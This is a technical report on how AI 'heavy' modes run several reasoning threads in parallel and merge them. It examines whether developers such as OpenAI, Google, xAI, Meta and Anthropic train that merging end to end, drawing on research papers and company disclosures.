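# Do parallel-reasoning AI products train the merging of their answers end to end?

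## How parallel-reasoning modes work and what end-to-end training would mean

Parallel reasoning is a way of using more computation to answer a hard question. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers now train these models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In parallel reasoning, the model writes several chains for the same question, separately and at the same time, and a further step merges them into one answer. Outsiders usually place products such as OpenAI's Pro modes, Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok Heavy in this category.

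In this report, a thread is one complete line of reasoning that a model produces for a question, independently of any other threads. A heavy mode is any product setting, under any brand name, that runs several threads on one question and returns one merged answer. Aggregation is the merging step, and the aggregator that performs it is a counting rule, a scoring model, or a language model that reads the threads.

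It is easier to find out how well the products score than how developers train the aggregator, or whether they train it jointly with the threads. When xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy, Lambert (2025) wrote in *xAI's Grok 4* that outsiders lacked the information to tell how closely it resembled OpenAI's o3-pro. The most ambitious possibility is "end-to-end" training, which in machine learning usually means tuning every stage of a process against the quality of the final result rather than giving each stage its own target.

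### From one question to one answer

Suppose a user types a difficult sum into a heavy mode, and the system sends the same prompt to five copies of one model. Each copy picks its next token partly at random, so the five threads differ, and no thread has access to another. When the threads finish, the aggregator takes all or part of them and returns a single answer. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes a model that generates N outputs $y^1, \dots, y^N$ for the same input and a function $\mathcal{F}$ that then combines them into $\hat{y} = \mathcal{F}(y^1, \dots, y^N)$.

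The merging function can be very simple. Voting, also called self-consistency, returns the answer that most threads reached. Selection, or best-of-N, scores the threads and returns the best one. In synthesis, a language model reads the threads and writes a new answer. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that a thread may contain a correct sub-derivation and still end in a wrong answer, and that hand-written rules such as voting discard the correct part. A synthesising model can use that part, but only if the reasoning is short enough for the model to read at once.

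Designs differ in how much of each thread the aggregator reads. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese laboratory StepFun, passes on only the conclusion of each thread, without the working. *ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025) keeps every thread available in full by reusing the internal state that the model computed while writing it. Merging can also happen more than once. In the largest PaCoRe setting, 32 threads run first, four more read the 32 conclusions, and a final thread reads the conclusions of those four and gives the answer.

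Other kinds of parallelism look similar from the outside. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) is one of several projects in which a model branches and rejoins within a single chain of reasoning, for instance to handle separate cases of a proof. In orchestrated systems, a lead model assigns different subtasks to helper models. Lambert reported that the industry's working assumption in 2025 included both this kind of orchestration and the simpler method of running the same prompt several times and ranking the results.

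### Why developers run threads side by side

The most practical reason to run reasoning threads in parallel is to reduce waiting time. A model must write a single chain in order, so doubling its length roughly doubles the wait. Wen and colleagues timed a model of 1.5 billion parameters on one graphics processor and found that 16 parallel threads took less than twice as long as one thread of the same length. This is because the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory, and one fetch of the model's parameters can serve all 16 threads. However, they timed only one question at a time. A busy server that already batches many users' requests has less idle capacity for extra threads, and total computation still rises with the number of threads.

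A single chain is also limited by the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, and has to stop when the window is full. Separate threads each get their own window. Hu and colleagues used about 1.8 million tokens per problem on a 2025 Harvard-MIT mathematics contest, with a limit of 131,072 tokens on any one generation. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 94.5%, while the model they started from scored 75.4% when it wrote single threads. Part of that gain comes from training the merging step, so it doesn't measure the effect of parallelism alone.

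Starting threads separately also adds variety, since they do not all share one bad opening. To test how well a model recovers from a bad start, Wen and colleagues collected failed solutions to competition problems, cut them off after 100 to 1,600 tokens, and had the same model continue from the fragment. Final accuracy fell as the flawed opening got longer.

The standard measure of what variety can buy is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right; pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging over problems the quantity

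$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. Their code-writing model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when one correct attempt out of 100 was enough. One mid-sized model did best at pass@1 with little randomness in its sampling (a temperature of 0.2) and best at pass@100 with much more (0.8). More randomness adds variety but makes each attempt less reliable, and developers face the same trade-off when they decide what to reward threads for.

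As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k is the score a system would get if an oracle picked its best attempt. Users have no such oracle, so a high pass@k does not by itself make a good product. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a small open model on the 2025 edition of an American high-school mathematics examination. The model was right 36% of the time with one attempt and 46% with voting over eight attempts, while at least one of the eight was right 61% of the time. An aggregator that only chooses among the threads cannot exceed that 61%. Training the aggregator is an attempt to close the gap between voting and this limit.

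### Rewarding what scored above average

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning. The model samples several answers to a problem whose solution the developer knows. Each answer receives an outcome reward, a score that depends only on whether the finished answer is right or good, often simply 1 or 0. The training program then adjusts the model so that answers which scored above average become more probable and those below average less so. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds its account on an update of this shape, the policy gradient:

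$$\Delta\theta \propto A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the problem and $y$ for the sampled answer. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer was than average, and a negative value reverses the direction.

In a widely used variant called GRPO, the average comes from a group of answers to the same problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (*Structure Over Scale*, 2026). The comparison stays within one problem because a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If all answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and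 the model learns nothing from that problem.

Standard GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer, so a clumsy step in a correct solution becomes more likely along with the good steps. Working out how much each part of a process contributed to the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder when the process has many threads and an aggregator.

### Five grades of training

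Heavy modes can involve five grades of training. They differ in which tokens become more or less probable and which reward causes the change.

| Grade | Tokens that training updates | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | None for the sake of merging | None on the merged answer |
| Prompted model | None for the sake of merging | None on the merged answer |
| Aggregator-only training | The aggregator's | Whether the merged answer is right |
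| Co-training with separate rewards | The aggregator's and the threads' | Merged answer for the aggregator; a reward of their own for the threads |
| End-to-end training | The aggregator's and the threads' | Whether the merged answer is right, for both |

"None for the sake of merging" means that the developer has not trained the model to work with an aggregator. A model in a heavy mode with a fixed rule may still have had a great deal of reinforcement learning, with each thread rewarded for its own answer. A scoring model used for selection has also been trained, normally on labelled solutions.

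Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRAL*, a Stanford project, write down the end-to-end objective. In words, it is the expected reward of a final answer that the aggregator writes after reading n sampled threads:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y_* \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{1:n})} \big[\, r(x, y_*) \,\big] \Big]$$

The model with parameters $\theta$ writes the threads $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The aggregator, with parameters $\phi$, reads the problem and the threads and writes $y_*$, the only text that the reward function $r$ scores. One model can fill both roles, in which case $\theta = \phi$. Aggregator-only training fits the same formula with the threads frozen, so only the writing of $y_*$ can improve. Hamid and colleagues note that voting fits it too, with a counting rule as the aggregator. A developer could therefore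 keep a simple vote and still train the threads on whether the vote's result is correct, so we can't infer from a simple aggregator how the developer trained the threads.

### Three threads for 17, two for 42

Suppose five threads attempt the sum. Threads A, B and C get 17, which is wrong, and D and E get 42, which is right. The estimated pass@1 is 0.4, and the estimated pass@2 is 0.7 because seven of the ten possible pairs contain at least one correct thread.

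With a **fixed rule**, voting returns 17 by three to two, and selection returns 42 if the scoring model ranks D or E highest and 17 otherwise. Nothing changes afterwards, so the same five threads would produce the same result again.

**Prompted model.** A language model reads the five threads and follows an instruction to merge them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, told the model that any, all or none of the solutions might be correct, and asked it to fix mistakes and combine useful ideas. The model might return 17 because most threads agree on it, 42 because it finds the mistake in A, B and C, or some third number. Again, nothing is reinforced. Hu and colleagues observed that on complex tasks such as coding, models without training in synthesis often disregard the threads and solve the problem from scratch, which wastes the computation already done.

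**Aggregator-only training.** The aggregator writes a group of answers from the same five threads. If two of eight answers are 42 and six are 17, the average reward is 0.25, so (leaving out the division by the standard deviation) each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training reinforces the tokens in which the aggregator compared the threads and rejected the majority answer. Because the threads are only input, D's sound derivation and A's slip receive no update. Zhao and colleagues, who label sets like this one "hard" because the majority is wrong, trained their main aggregator this way on solutions from an unchanged model. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar stage for a released model, in which the aggregator's input is drawn from a pool of 24 stored attempts per problem.

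When one model both writes the threads and aggregates them, training on the aggregator's tokens can also change how it writes threads, because the two roles share parameters. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a study led by Meta's research laboratory, trained a small model only on aggregation as a comparison. Its average accuracy on single threads rose from 15.5% to 19.7% over four mathematics benchmarks, although no thread had received a reward. An improvement in the threads therefore does not prove that they were trained directly.

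**Co-training with separate rewards.** The aggregator learns as before, and each thread now also learns from its own reward. If that reward is individual correctness, the average is 0.4, so D and E each get an advantage of +0.6, and A, B and C each get −0.4. Aggarwal and colleagues instead reward the threads by pass@k, to keep them varied. With k = 2, a pair succeeds if either thread is correct, and 7 of the 10 possible pairs do, so the average is 0.7. Every pair that includes D succeeds, so D's advantage is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3. Two of the four pairs that include A succeed, so A's is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The penalty for a wrong thread is half as large as before, which leaves more room for unusual approaches. Under either reward, the merged answer has no direct effect on the threads, so D and E are reinforced even if the aggregator returns 17.

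In end-to-end training, the reward for the merged answer is also used to train the threads. Suppose the aggregator reads threads A to E and writes the correct answer, 42, in three of four attempts, so this set of threads scores 0.75. Another set of five threads on the same problem leads to 42 in one of four attempts and scores 0.25. The average is 0.5, so every thread in the better set gets an advantage of +0.25, including the three that ended in 17.

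Rewarding A, B and C can make sense because a thread with a wrong answer may still help the aggregator. Thread A may have set the sum up correctly and slipped in the last line, and its set-up may have allowed the aggregator to confirm 42. Hamid and colleagues want training to preserve threads of that kind. The drawback is that the reward is noisy. A gains even if it contributed nothing, and if the aggregator had returned 17 every time, D and E would have lost probability despite being right. Hamid and colleagues try to reduce this noise by drawing several overlapping sets from a larger pool of threads and crediting each thread with the average result of the sets that contain it.

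### Four meanings of "end to end"

Authors use the phrase for quite different grades of training:

- Wen and colleagues call *ParaThinker* an end-to-end framework, but they train it by supervised fine-tuning, that is, by having the model imitate reasoning sampled from a stronger one. No reward on a merged answer is involved.
- Hu and colleagues describe their model as "trained end-to-end" with outcome-based reinforcement learning. In their training runs the aggregator read conclusions from a stored pool that an earlier model had written, and the reward reached only the synthesis step. That is aggregator-only training.
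- Aggarwal and colleagues say that they train both stages "online and end-to-end". Both stages do learn, from fresh samples, but the threads answer to pass@k and the aggregator to its own correctness. That is co-training with separate rewards. They argue that the threads thereby become well suited to aggregation, yet in their formulas nothing about the merged answer enters a thread's reward, so any such fit has to come indirectly, through variety and shared parameters.
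- Hamid and colleagues use the phrase for a system in which the final reward is the only reward and updates the threads too, the sense adopted here.

None of these uses is dishonest, since "end to end" can reasonably refer to a complete pipeline or to a single training run. But if a company says it trained a heavy mode end to end with reinforcement learning, that would fit at least three of the five grades, so the reader also needs to know which tokens the final reward reaches.

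The same check works for orchestrated systems. In *Hermes*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) train a lead model that delegates work to copies of itself and is rewarded for a correct final answer. The training updates use only the lead model's tokens and treat the helpers' reports as input. The researchers write that training the helpers too would mean assigning credit to individual helpers' outcomes, which they leave to future work.

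## What OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI and Google describe their heavy modes in launch posts, developer guides and system cards (reports on how a developer trained and tested a new model). These documents show that both companies run reasoning in parallel. The companies are vaguer about the merging, and they do not identify any reward for a merged answer or the tokens that such a reward would update. Outsiders can only interpret OpenAI's remark that Pro is the "same underlying model" as the standard version and Google's mention of "novel reinforcement learning techniques" for Deep Think. Neither statement settles how the company trained the merging. xAI, Meta and Anthropic have described how they combine several attempts, but those descriptions also reveal little about training.

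### OpenAI's Pro modes

OpenAI at first presented Pro simply as extra effort. In its documentation page for o3-pro, one of the earlier Pro models, it writes that the model "uses more compute to think harder". OpenAI offers o3-pro only through its Responses API, an interface that lets outside programs call its models, partly, it says, because this interface supports "multi-turn model interactions before responding". That phrase could mean several calls to the model for a single request, or one chain of reasoning that sometimes pauses to use a tool.

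OpenAI was more specific about GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, defines gpt-5-thinking-pro as its ordinary reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, in "a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". Test-time compute is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. OpenAI also lists gpt-5-thinking-pro as the successor to o3-pro, which suggests, but does not establish, that o3-pro worked in a similar way.

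OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as "the same underlying model" in a setting with parallel test-time compute. Outsiders now rely on this description, but OpenAI included it to explain why it generally treats the standard model's safety results as a guide to Pro's, not to describe how Pro was trained.

Together, the two cards show that the standard model does the reasoning in Pro and that some of this reasoning happens in parallel. They do not specify the number of threads or how the outputs are aggregated. Parallel test-time compute can use voting, selection or synthesis.

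Both cards also have a paragraph on training, and its wording is almost identical in the two, though they appeared more than eight months apart. OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, and that they learn to "try different strategies" and recognise their mistakes. This describes what a model does within one thread. The paragraph doesn't show that OpenAI trains nothing else, because a stock description may omit a new training method.

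With GPT-5.6, developers use Pro by switching their model's reasoning mode from "standard" to "pro" instead of choosing a separate Pro model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, pro mode "applies more model work to a request before returning a single final answer", and developers do not need to ask for several candidate answers in their prompts. That advice would make sense if the mode already produced several candidates, but OpenAI does not confirm that it does, and the guide's description of pro mode does not mention parallel threads. Pro mode is probably the same kind of setting as GPT-5.5 Pro, but this is an inference from its name and the single final answer.

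OpenAI writes in its current guide to reasoning models that pro mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer" and bills the tokens at the selected model's standard rates. "Aggregates" here refers to adding up tokens for billing, though it could be misread as a description of merging answers. The GPT-5.6 guide is clearer, stating that the mode aggregates the tokens from the extra work "in reported usage".

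The range of models that support pro mode is slightly more informative. Pro mode works with every GPT-5.6 model, from the flagship Sol to the cheap Luna, at any reasoning effort the model supports. The current guide offers it for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. This range suggests a general wrapper, such as a voting rule or a merging prompt, but OpenAI could also have trained all of these models to aggregate answers. The billing suggests that the selected model also merges the answers, but pricing is a commercial decision, and OpenAI might not charge for a small scoring model.

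### Why "same model" does not mean untrained merging

If Pro is the same model as the standard version, it is reasonable to infer from the GPT-5.5 card that OpenAI did not train a special model for Pro. OpenAI could still have trained the merging, rather than relying on a fixed rule or a prompt, because a developer can train one set of weights both to produce answers and to merge them.

Suppose, for illustration, that in most of GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning exercises, OpenAI gave the model a bare problem and had it write one chain of reasoning. In the rest, the prompt also contained five finished threads, and the model was rewarded for writing a correct merged answer. Both kinds of exercise updated the same weights. To answer the sum from the previous section, Pro would then call those weights five times with the bare question and once with the five threads that ended in 17 or 42 added.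 OpenAI could truthfully call this the same underlying model in a parallel setting, even though it had trained the aggregation. If the reward for the merged answer also trained the model's writing of the five threads, the training would be end to end, still with only one model.

Some published systems use the same weights in their parallel and ordinary modes and were still trained to merge answers. One is StepFun's STEP3-VL-10B, a released model whose reinforcement learning included a stage on merging stored attempts. Shared weights therefore don't show that a model wasn't trained to merge.

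Read literally, the statement rules out a separate version of GPT-5.5 specially trained to write Pro's threads, so any training for merging would have gone into the weights that standard users also get. It may not rule out an extra component, such as a scoring model that ranks the finished threads, because "underlying" could refer only to the model that does the reasoning.

An outsider could give the standard model a set of finished threads and ask it to merge them. If it did this badly while Pro did well on the same problems, that would suggest that Pro uses a component that standard users do not have. A good result would be harder to interpret, because a very capable model might compare solutions well without special training.

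OpenAI's statement is very weak evidence for or against Pro's merging being trained end to end. OpenAI would have had the same reason to write it if Pro used a simple vote, a prompt, or a model trained end to end, because in each case the standard model's safety results would have seemed relevant to Pro.

### OpenAI's separate multi-agent feature

Alongside pro mode, OpenAI introduced a beta feature called multi-agent, in which a root agent divides a task among subagents. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Multi-agent*, all the agents use the same model. By default, up to three subagents work at once, and subagents can create further subagents. The root agent reads their reports and writes the final response.

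This is an orchestrated system, because the subagents normally work on different parts of a task. In one of OpenAI's examples, three agents review the same change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. But OpenAI also recommends the feature for exploring separate approaches to one problem, and if the root agent gave each subagent the whole question, the system would be a heavy mode with synthesis.

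OpenAI's subagent feature relies at least partly on prompting. When a developer turns it on, OpenAI's system gives the model six actions, such as creating a subagent, sending it a message or waiting for its report, and adds instructions for using them. Developers can add their own instructions. In an example prompt for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tells the agent to wait for two subagents' results and combine them into one summary.

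According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company trained GPT-6 Astra to split up a task and "delegate work to subagents" running in parallel. This is a more direct statement about training for parallel work than anything in the two system cards. It doesn't cover synthesizing the subagents' reports, and OpenAI does not explain whether the reward for the final answer also updates the tokens that the subagents write. The description would fit Li and colleagues' *Hermes*, which trains only the lead model, and a system trained end to end equally well.

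In the same guide, OpenAI warns that messages between agents "may contain grammar or spacing errors" and supplies a prompt to keep them legible for human readers. One possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewarded the results of the agents' cooperation but not the readability of their messages, so that the language gradually drifted. If so, OpenAI's training covered at least some messages between agents. This is a guess, and the errors could have another cause, such as a general habit of terse writing that the model picked up elsewhere.

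The evidence about delegation does not apply to Pro. OpenAI lists multi-agent orchestration and pro mode as separate capabilities of the GPT-6 models and has not said that pro mode uses the training in delegation.

### Google's Deep Think

Google has published more about aggregation. Jack Rae, who led the work on "thinking" in Gemini, described Deep Think in a conference talk, *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (AI Engineer, 2025). Rae called it a very high-budget mode on top of Gemini 2.5 Pro that uses much deeper chains of thought, as well as parallel chains that "can integrate with each other to produce better responses". An animation in the talk showed a proof by contradiction branching into two ideas, one using Rolle's theorem and the other using Newton's inequalities, and then joining them into a finished proof. Rae said there was not much to take away from the video.

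Google's written descriptions are similar. On 21 July 2025, after an advanced version of Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the system can "simultaneously explore and combine multiple possible solutions". In *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, the 1 August launch post for the public version, Google writes that Gemini generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them "over time" before it arrives at the best answer.

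These phrases suggest synthesis, because neither a voting rule nor a scoring model that picks a winner can combine two half-finished arguments. OODA Loop's news brief *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* says the system uses its parallel ideas "to choose the best answer", which sounds more like selection, but this is a paraphrase, and Google's own wording deserves more weight. The words "over time" may mean that Deep Think merges in several rounds, as PaCoRe does, or that one line of reasoning can draw on another before either has finished. In the second case, the lines would not be independent, so they would not be threads in the sense used here.

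None of this requires special training, since a prompt can also tell a model to revise and combine ideas. The main evidence about training is in the launch post, where Google reports "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that push Gemini to use "these extended reasoning paths". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published the same day, describes a model that "uses parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test multiple hypotheses at once". It also links the new techniques to data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

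The sentence may mean that Google trained the model to write longer threads. In the launch post, it follows a paragraph about giving Gemini more "thinking time", so "these extended reasoning paths" most naturally refers to longer reasoning. The types of data also fit this reading, since long proofs give a model practice in long reasoning. According to Rae's talk, ordinary Gemini models already learn how to use their thinking tokens from outcome rewards alone. TechTarget interpreted the sentence this way in its explainer, which describes "training the model to use longer reasoning paths". If this reading is correct, the aggregator might still be a model that was prompted, but not trained, to merge answers.

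Alternatively, the reinforcement learning may have taught the model to make better use of several threads together. The passage in the launch post appears under a heading about Gemini's *parallel* thinking time, and the model card mentions reinforcement learning and parallel thinking in the same phrase. InfoQ (2025) took it this way, reporting that the techniques encourage the model to use the paths "to test multiple hypotheses at once". This interpretation would imply at least aggregator-only training.

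Google may also have trained both the threads and the merging of their answers. It does not specify how it rewarded the threads, so this could have been either co-training with separate rewards or end-to-end training.

Google's advance may lie in how it grades proofs rather than in how it merges answers. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can compare a final number with the correct one, and a proof has no such number. Google describes its techniques as able to "leverage more" theorem-proving data, which is consistent with a better way of grading proofs. That would be a real advance, but it wouldn't show whether Google trains the aggregator end to end.

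The evidence that Google trained for longer reasoning is strong, because both the order of the paragraphs and the choice of data support it. The only evidence that it trained an aggregator is a heading and a one-line product description, neither of which Google wrote to explain its training. It is reasonable to think that Google trained the merging, but these documents don't prove it.

TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) noted that Google had at the time given no details of the new algorithm, but took it to be the key component of Deep Think. The published scores cannot confirm this. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Deep Think scored 34.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. On the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, they scored 60.7% and 31.6%. But Deep Think also had extra reinforcement learning, access to a curated collection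 of mathematics solutions, more time and parallel reasoning, and Google did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of any of these.

Rae also said that improvements to the base model and to Deep Think's "algorithmic ingredients" would stack. This suggests that Google can develop Deep Think as a separate layer and add it to each new model, which would be easiest if a rule or a prompt merged the answers. A trained aggregator could also stack this way if Google retrained it for every new base model. Rae spoke before the August release, so the talk may not describe everything Google had added by then.

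### From a trained variant to a setting

In 2025, OpenAI called Pro a setting of its standard model, while Google wrote that it had "additionally trained" Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. That training was on top of the standard recipe, but its purpose is unclear.

Google described Deep Think differently in the next generation of Gemini. Its November *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) calls Deep Think "an optional setting" that improves problem-solving "at time of inference", meaning while the model answers. The change has at least three possible explanations. Google may have moved the special training into Gemini 3 Pro itself, so that Deep Think no longer needed its own weights. It may have dropped that training because the new base model did well enough without it. Or it may still have trained a separate variant and used "setting" for what the user sees, which is plausible because users of the 2.5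 version also reached Deep Think by pressing a button with 2.5 Pro selected. Like OpenAI's "same underlying model", the word "setting" is too ambiguous to show which explanation is right.

Google's later announcements focus on results. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) attributes the new version's scores to "advanced parallel reasoning" that explores several hypotheses at once, and says that this version builds on the 2.5 variants. This could mean that Google carried over the training methods, the merging procedure, or both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, a product page with results from February 2026, describes a mode on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro and reports 81.5% on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. It mentions neither the training nor the merging. The page also refers to "specialized versions" of Deep Think that won gold-medal results at mathematics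 and programming championships, so competition results do not necessarily describe the mode that subscribers use.

Google has also been working on orchestration in the Gemini 4 generation. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* that Google previewed an agent "swarm" feature in Antigravity, its programming tool. If swarms divide work among agents, as the name suggests, they are comparable to OpenAI's multi-agent feature and are not evidence about how Deep Think merges its threads.

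### xAI, Meta and Anthropic

Elon Musk, who heads xAI, said during the Grok 4 Heavy launch broadcast in July 2025 that several agents work on a problem independently and then compare notes, like a study group. He stressed that this is not a majority vote, because often only one agent finds the trick that solves the problem, and the others can recognise it once they see it. In the example of the sum, the three threads that reached 17 could switch to 42 after seeing the work of the two that reached it.

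If Musk's description is accurate, it rules out simple voting. It also goes beyond the two designs that Lambert reported as the industry's working assumption that year, orchestration and ranking repeated attempts, because ranking involves no exchange between the agents. But Musk was speaking informally at a product launch, and he did not say whether xAI had trained the agents to compare notes. Copies of an ordinary model could do this without such training if prompted to.

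In Grok 4.20 multi-agent, a 2026 product, a leader agent writes the final response using the other agents' work, according to xAI's developer documentation. The aggregator is therefore a language model that synthesizes the other agents' work. Because the agents can also do research and use tools, the product resembles OpenAI's multi-agent feature as much as it resembles a heavy mode in the strict sense.

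Meta introduced Contemplating mode with its Muse Spark model in April 2026, as a competitor to Deep Think and GPT Pro. In the launch post, Meta describes it as a group of agents that reason in parallel, so the system can use more computation without a much longer wait. In the same post, Meta discusses reinforcement learning with a penalty for long thinking. The penalty applies to how much a model writes before it answers, so it is not evidence that Meta trained the model to merge the agents' answers.

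Meta's research laboratory also led Aggarwal and colleagues' study of co-training with separate rewards. The study shows that people at Meta know how to train both stages. Contemplating mode may use the same method, but that is a guess, because companies publish many methods that they never put into a product.

Anthropic's disclosures concern benchmark results. Its February 2025 post on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported 84.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The method used the compute of 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic noted that the released model did not offer this method. In May 2025, it used a related procedure to test Claude 4 on software repairs. The system discarded attempts that broke the software's visible tests, and an internal scoring model picked the best of the rest. This raised Claude Sonnet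 4's score from 72.7% to 80.2%.

Both methods select an answer. Anthropic trained the scoring model to judge finished attempts, and nothing in its notes suggests that picking a winner affected how Claude learned to write them. The notes are unusually clear about the method, perhaps because a company has to explain a benchmark score that its customers cannot reproduce. However, they describe test procedures from 2025, so they don't show how a later Anthropic product might merge its threads.

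### The disclosures side by side

| Developer | Product | Stated aggregation | Stated training | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pro modes | A single final answer; no method given | General reinforcement learning for reasoning | Number of threads, aggregator, any reward for the merged answer |
| OpenAI | Multi-agent | Root agent synthesises the subagents' work | GPT-6 Astra trained to divide and delegate work | Training of the synthesis and of the subagents |
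| Google | Deep Think | Revises or combines ideas | For 2.5, "novel" reinforcement learning for extended reasoning | Whether that training covered merging; the rewards; training of later versions |
| xAI | Grok 4 Heavy | Agents compare notes; not a majority vote | None in Musk's account | Whether a prompt or training produces the comparison |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 multi-agent | Leader agent writes the final response | None in the description of the leader | Training of the leader and the other agents |
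| Meta | Contemplating mode | Agents reason in parallel | Penalty for long thinking | Merging method and any training for it |
| Anthropic | Benchmark procedures, 2025 | Selection by a scoring model | A learned scoring model | How Anthropic trained the scoring model |

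## The view that answers are merged by rule or by prompt

The developers' disclosures are consistent with a simple design in which a heavy mode runs an ordinary reasoning model several times and merges the answers with a fixed rule or a prompt. On this view, developers focus training on making each thread good, and the aggregator only has to recover what the threads already contain.

A developer would have good reasons to merge answers by rule or by prompt. Neither needs extra training, which saves money and avoids damaging skills the model already has. Both work on any model as soon as it is ready, which would explain how OpenAI can offer pro mode on every GPT-5.6 model.

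Merging by prompt can capture most of the available gain. In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Thinking the problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT mathematics contest. The average thread was right 69.4% of the time, and when Claude was prompted to merge 16 threads, its accuracy rose to 85.8%. At least one of the 16 threads was right on 86.7% of the problems, so a trained aggregator that only chose among them could have added at most 0.9 percentage points.

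### Voting and shared errors

To hold a vote, a program strips each thread down to its final answer, groups the answers that match and returns the largest group. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* writes voting and selection as

$$\hat{y}_{\text{vote}} = \operatorname{mode}(a_1, \dots, a_N), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{select}} = a_{n^*} \;\text{ with }\; n^* = \arg\max_{n}\, r(Q, R_n)$$

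where $Q$ is the question, $R_n$ is a thread, $a_n$ is the answer it reached and $r$ is the scoring function.

The right answer can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can select the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are spread over many values. On a set of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 threads raised the score of Google's older PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%.

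When many threads make the same error, voting can lower accuracy instead. As the number of threads grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Suppose a model answers the earlier sum with 42 (right) 40% of the time and with 17 (wrong) 60% of the time. A vote of five threads is right about 32% of the time, and a vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Shared errors may be why voting sometimes scored below the average thread in Wang, Guo and colleagues' tests. With eight threads on GPQA, the open model GLM 4.6 scored 79.8% by voting, compared with 82.9% for its average thread.

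Voting also works only if software can tell which answers match. Two computer programs can both be correct without sharing a single line, and no two research reports are identical. Meng and Zhang (2026) left voting out of their programming tests in *ODSA* for this reason.

### Selection is only as good as the scorer

Selection can handle programs and reports, because a scorer does not have to match one answer with another. However, *TRACE* (2026) points out that most scoring models rate each candidate independently. Such a scorer cannot detect when another thread contradicts a doubtful step.

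The scorer that needs the least computation is the model's own stated confidence. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran three open models eight times each on six sets of research questions. For the smallest, GLM-4.7-Flash, returning the most confident answer raised the average score from 30.0 to 39.0. Voting raised it only to 32.8, partly because three of the six sets have no short answers to count. But confidence was a poor way to choose among long answers. On a set of difficult medical questions, MiniMax-M2.5's most confident answers scored 8.8, below its average of 9.7.

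A stronger method is to have a model compare all the candidates and select the best. Meng and Zhang compared this method, selection, with voting and synthesis on 50 questions from an audited subset of Humanity's Last Exam without images. They gave each method about the same budget per question and used the same model for every role. Selection and synthesis also started from the same candidates. The scores below are percentages, averaged over three runs.

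| Model | Single answer | Voting | Selection by a judge | Synthesis in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.7 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 60.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 69.3 |

With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but Gemma's result is too large to dismiss. When Gemma acted as a judge, it scored below a single answer, but it gained 18 points when it could write its own answer. DeepSeek did better with selection than with synthesis. A developer would therefore have to test which method suits each model, which weakens the claim that one simple aggregator works everywhere.

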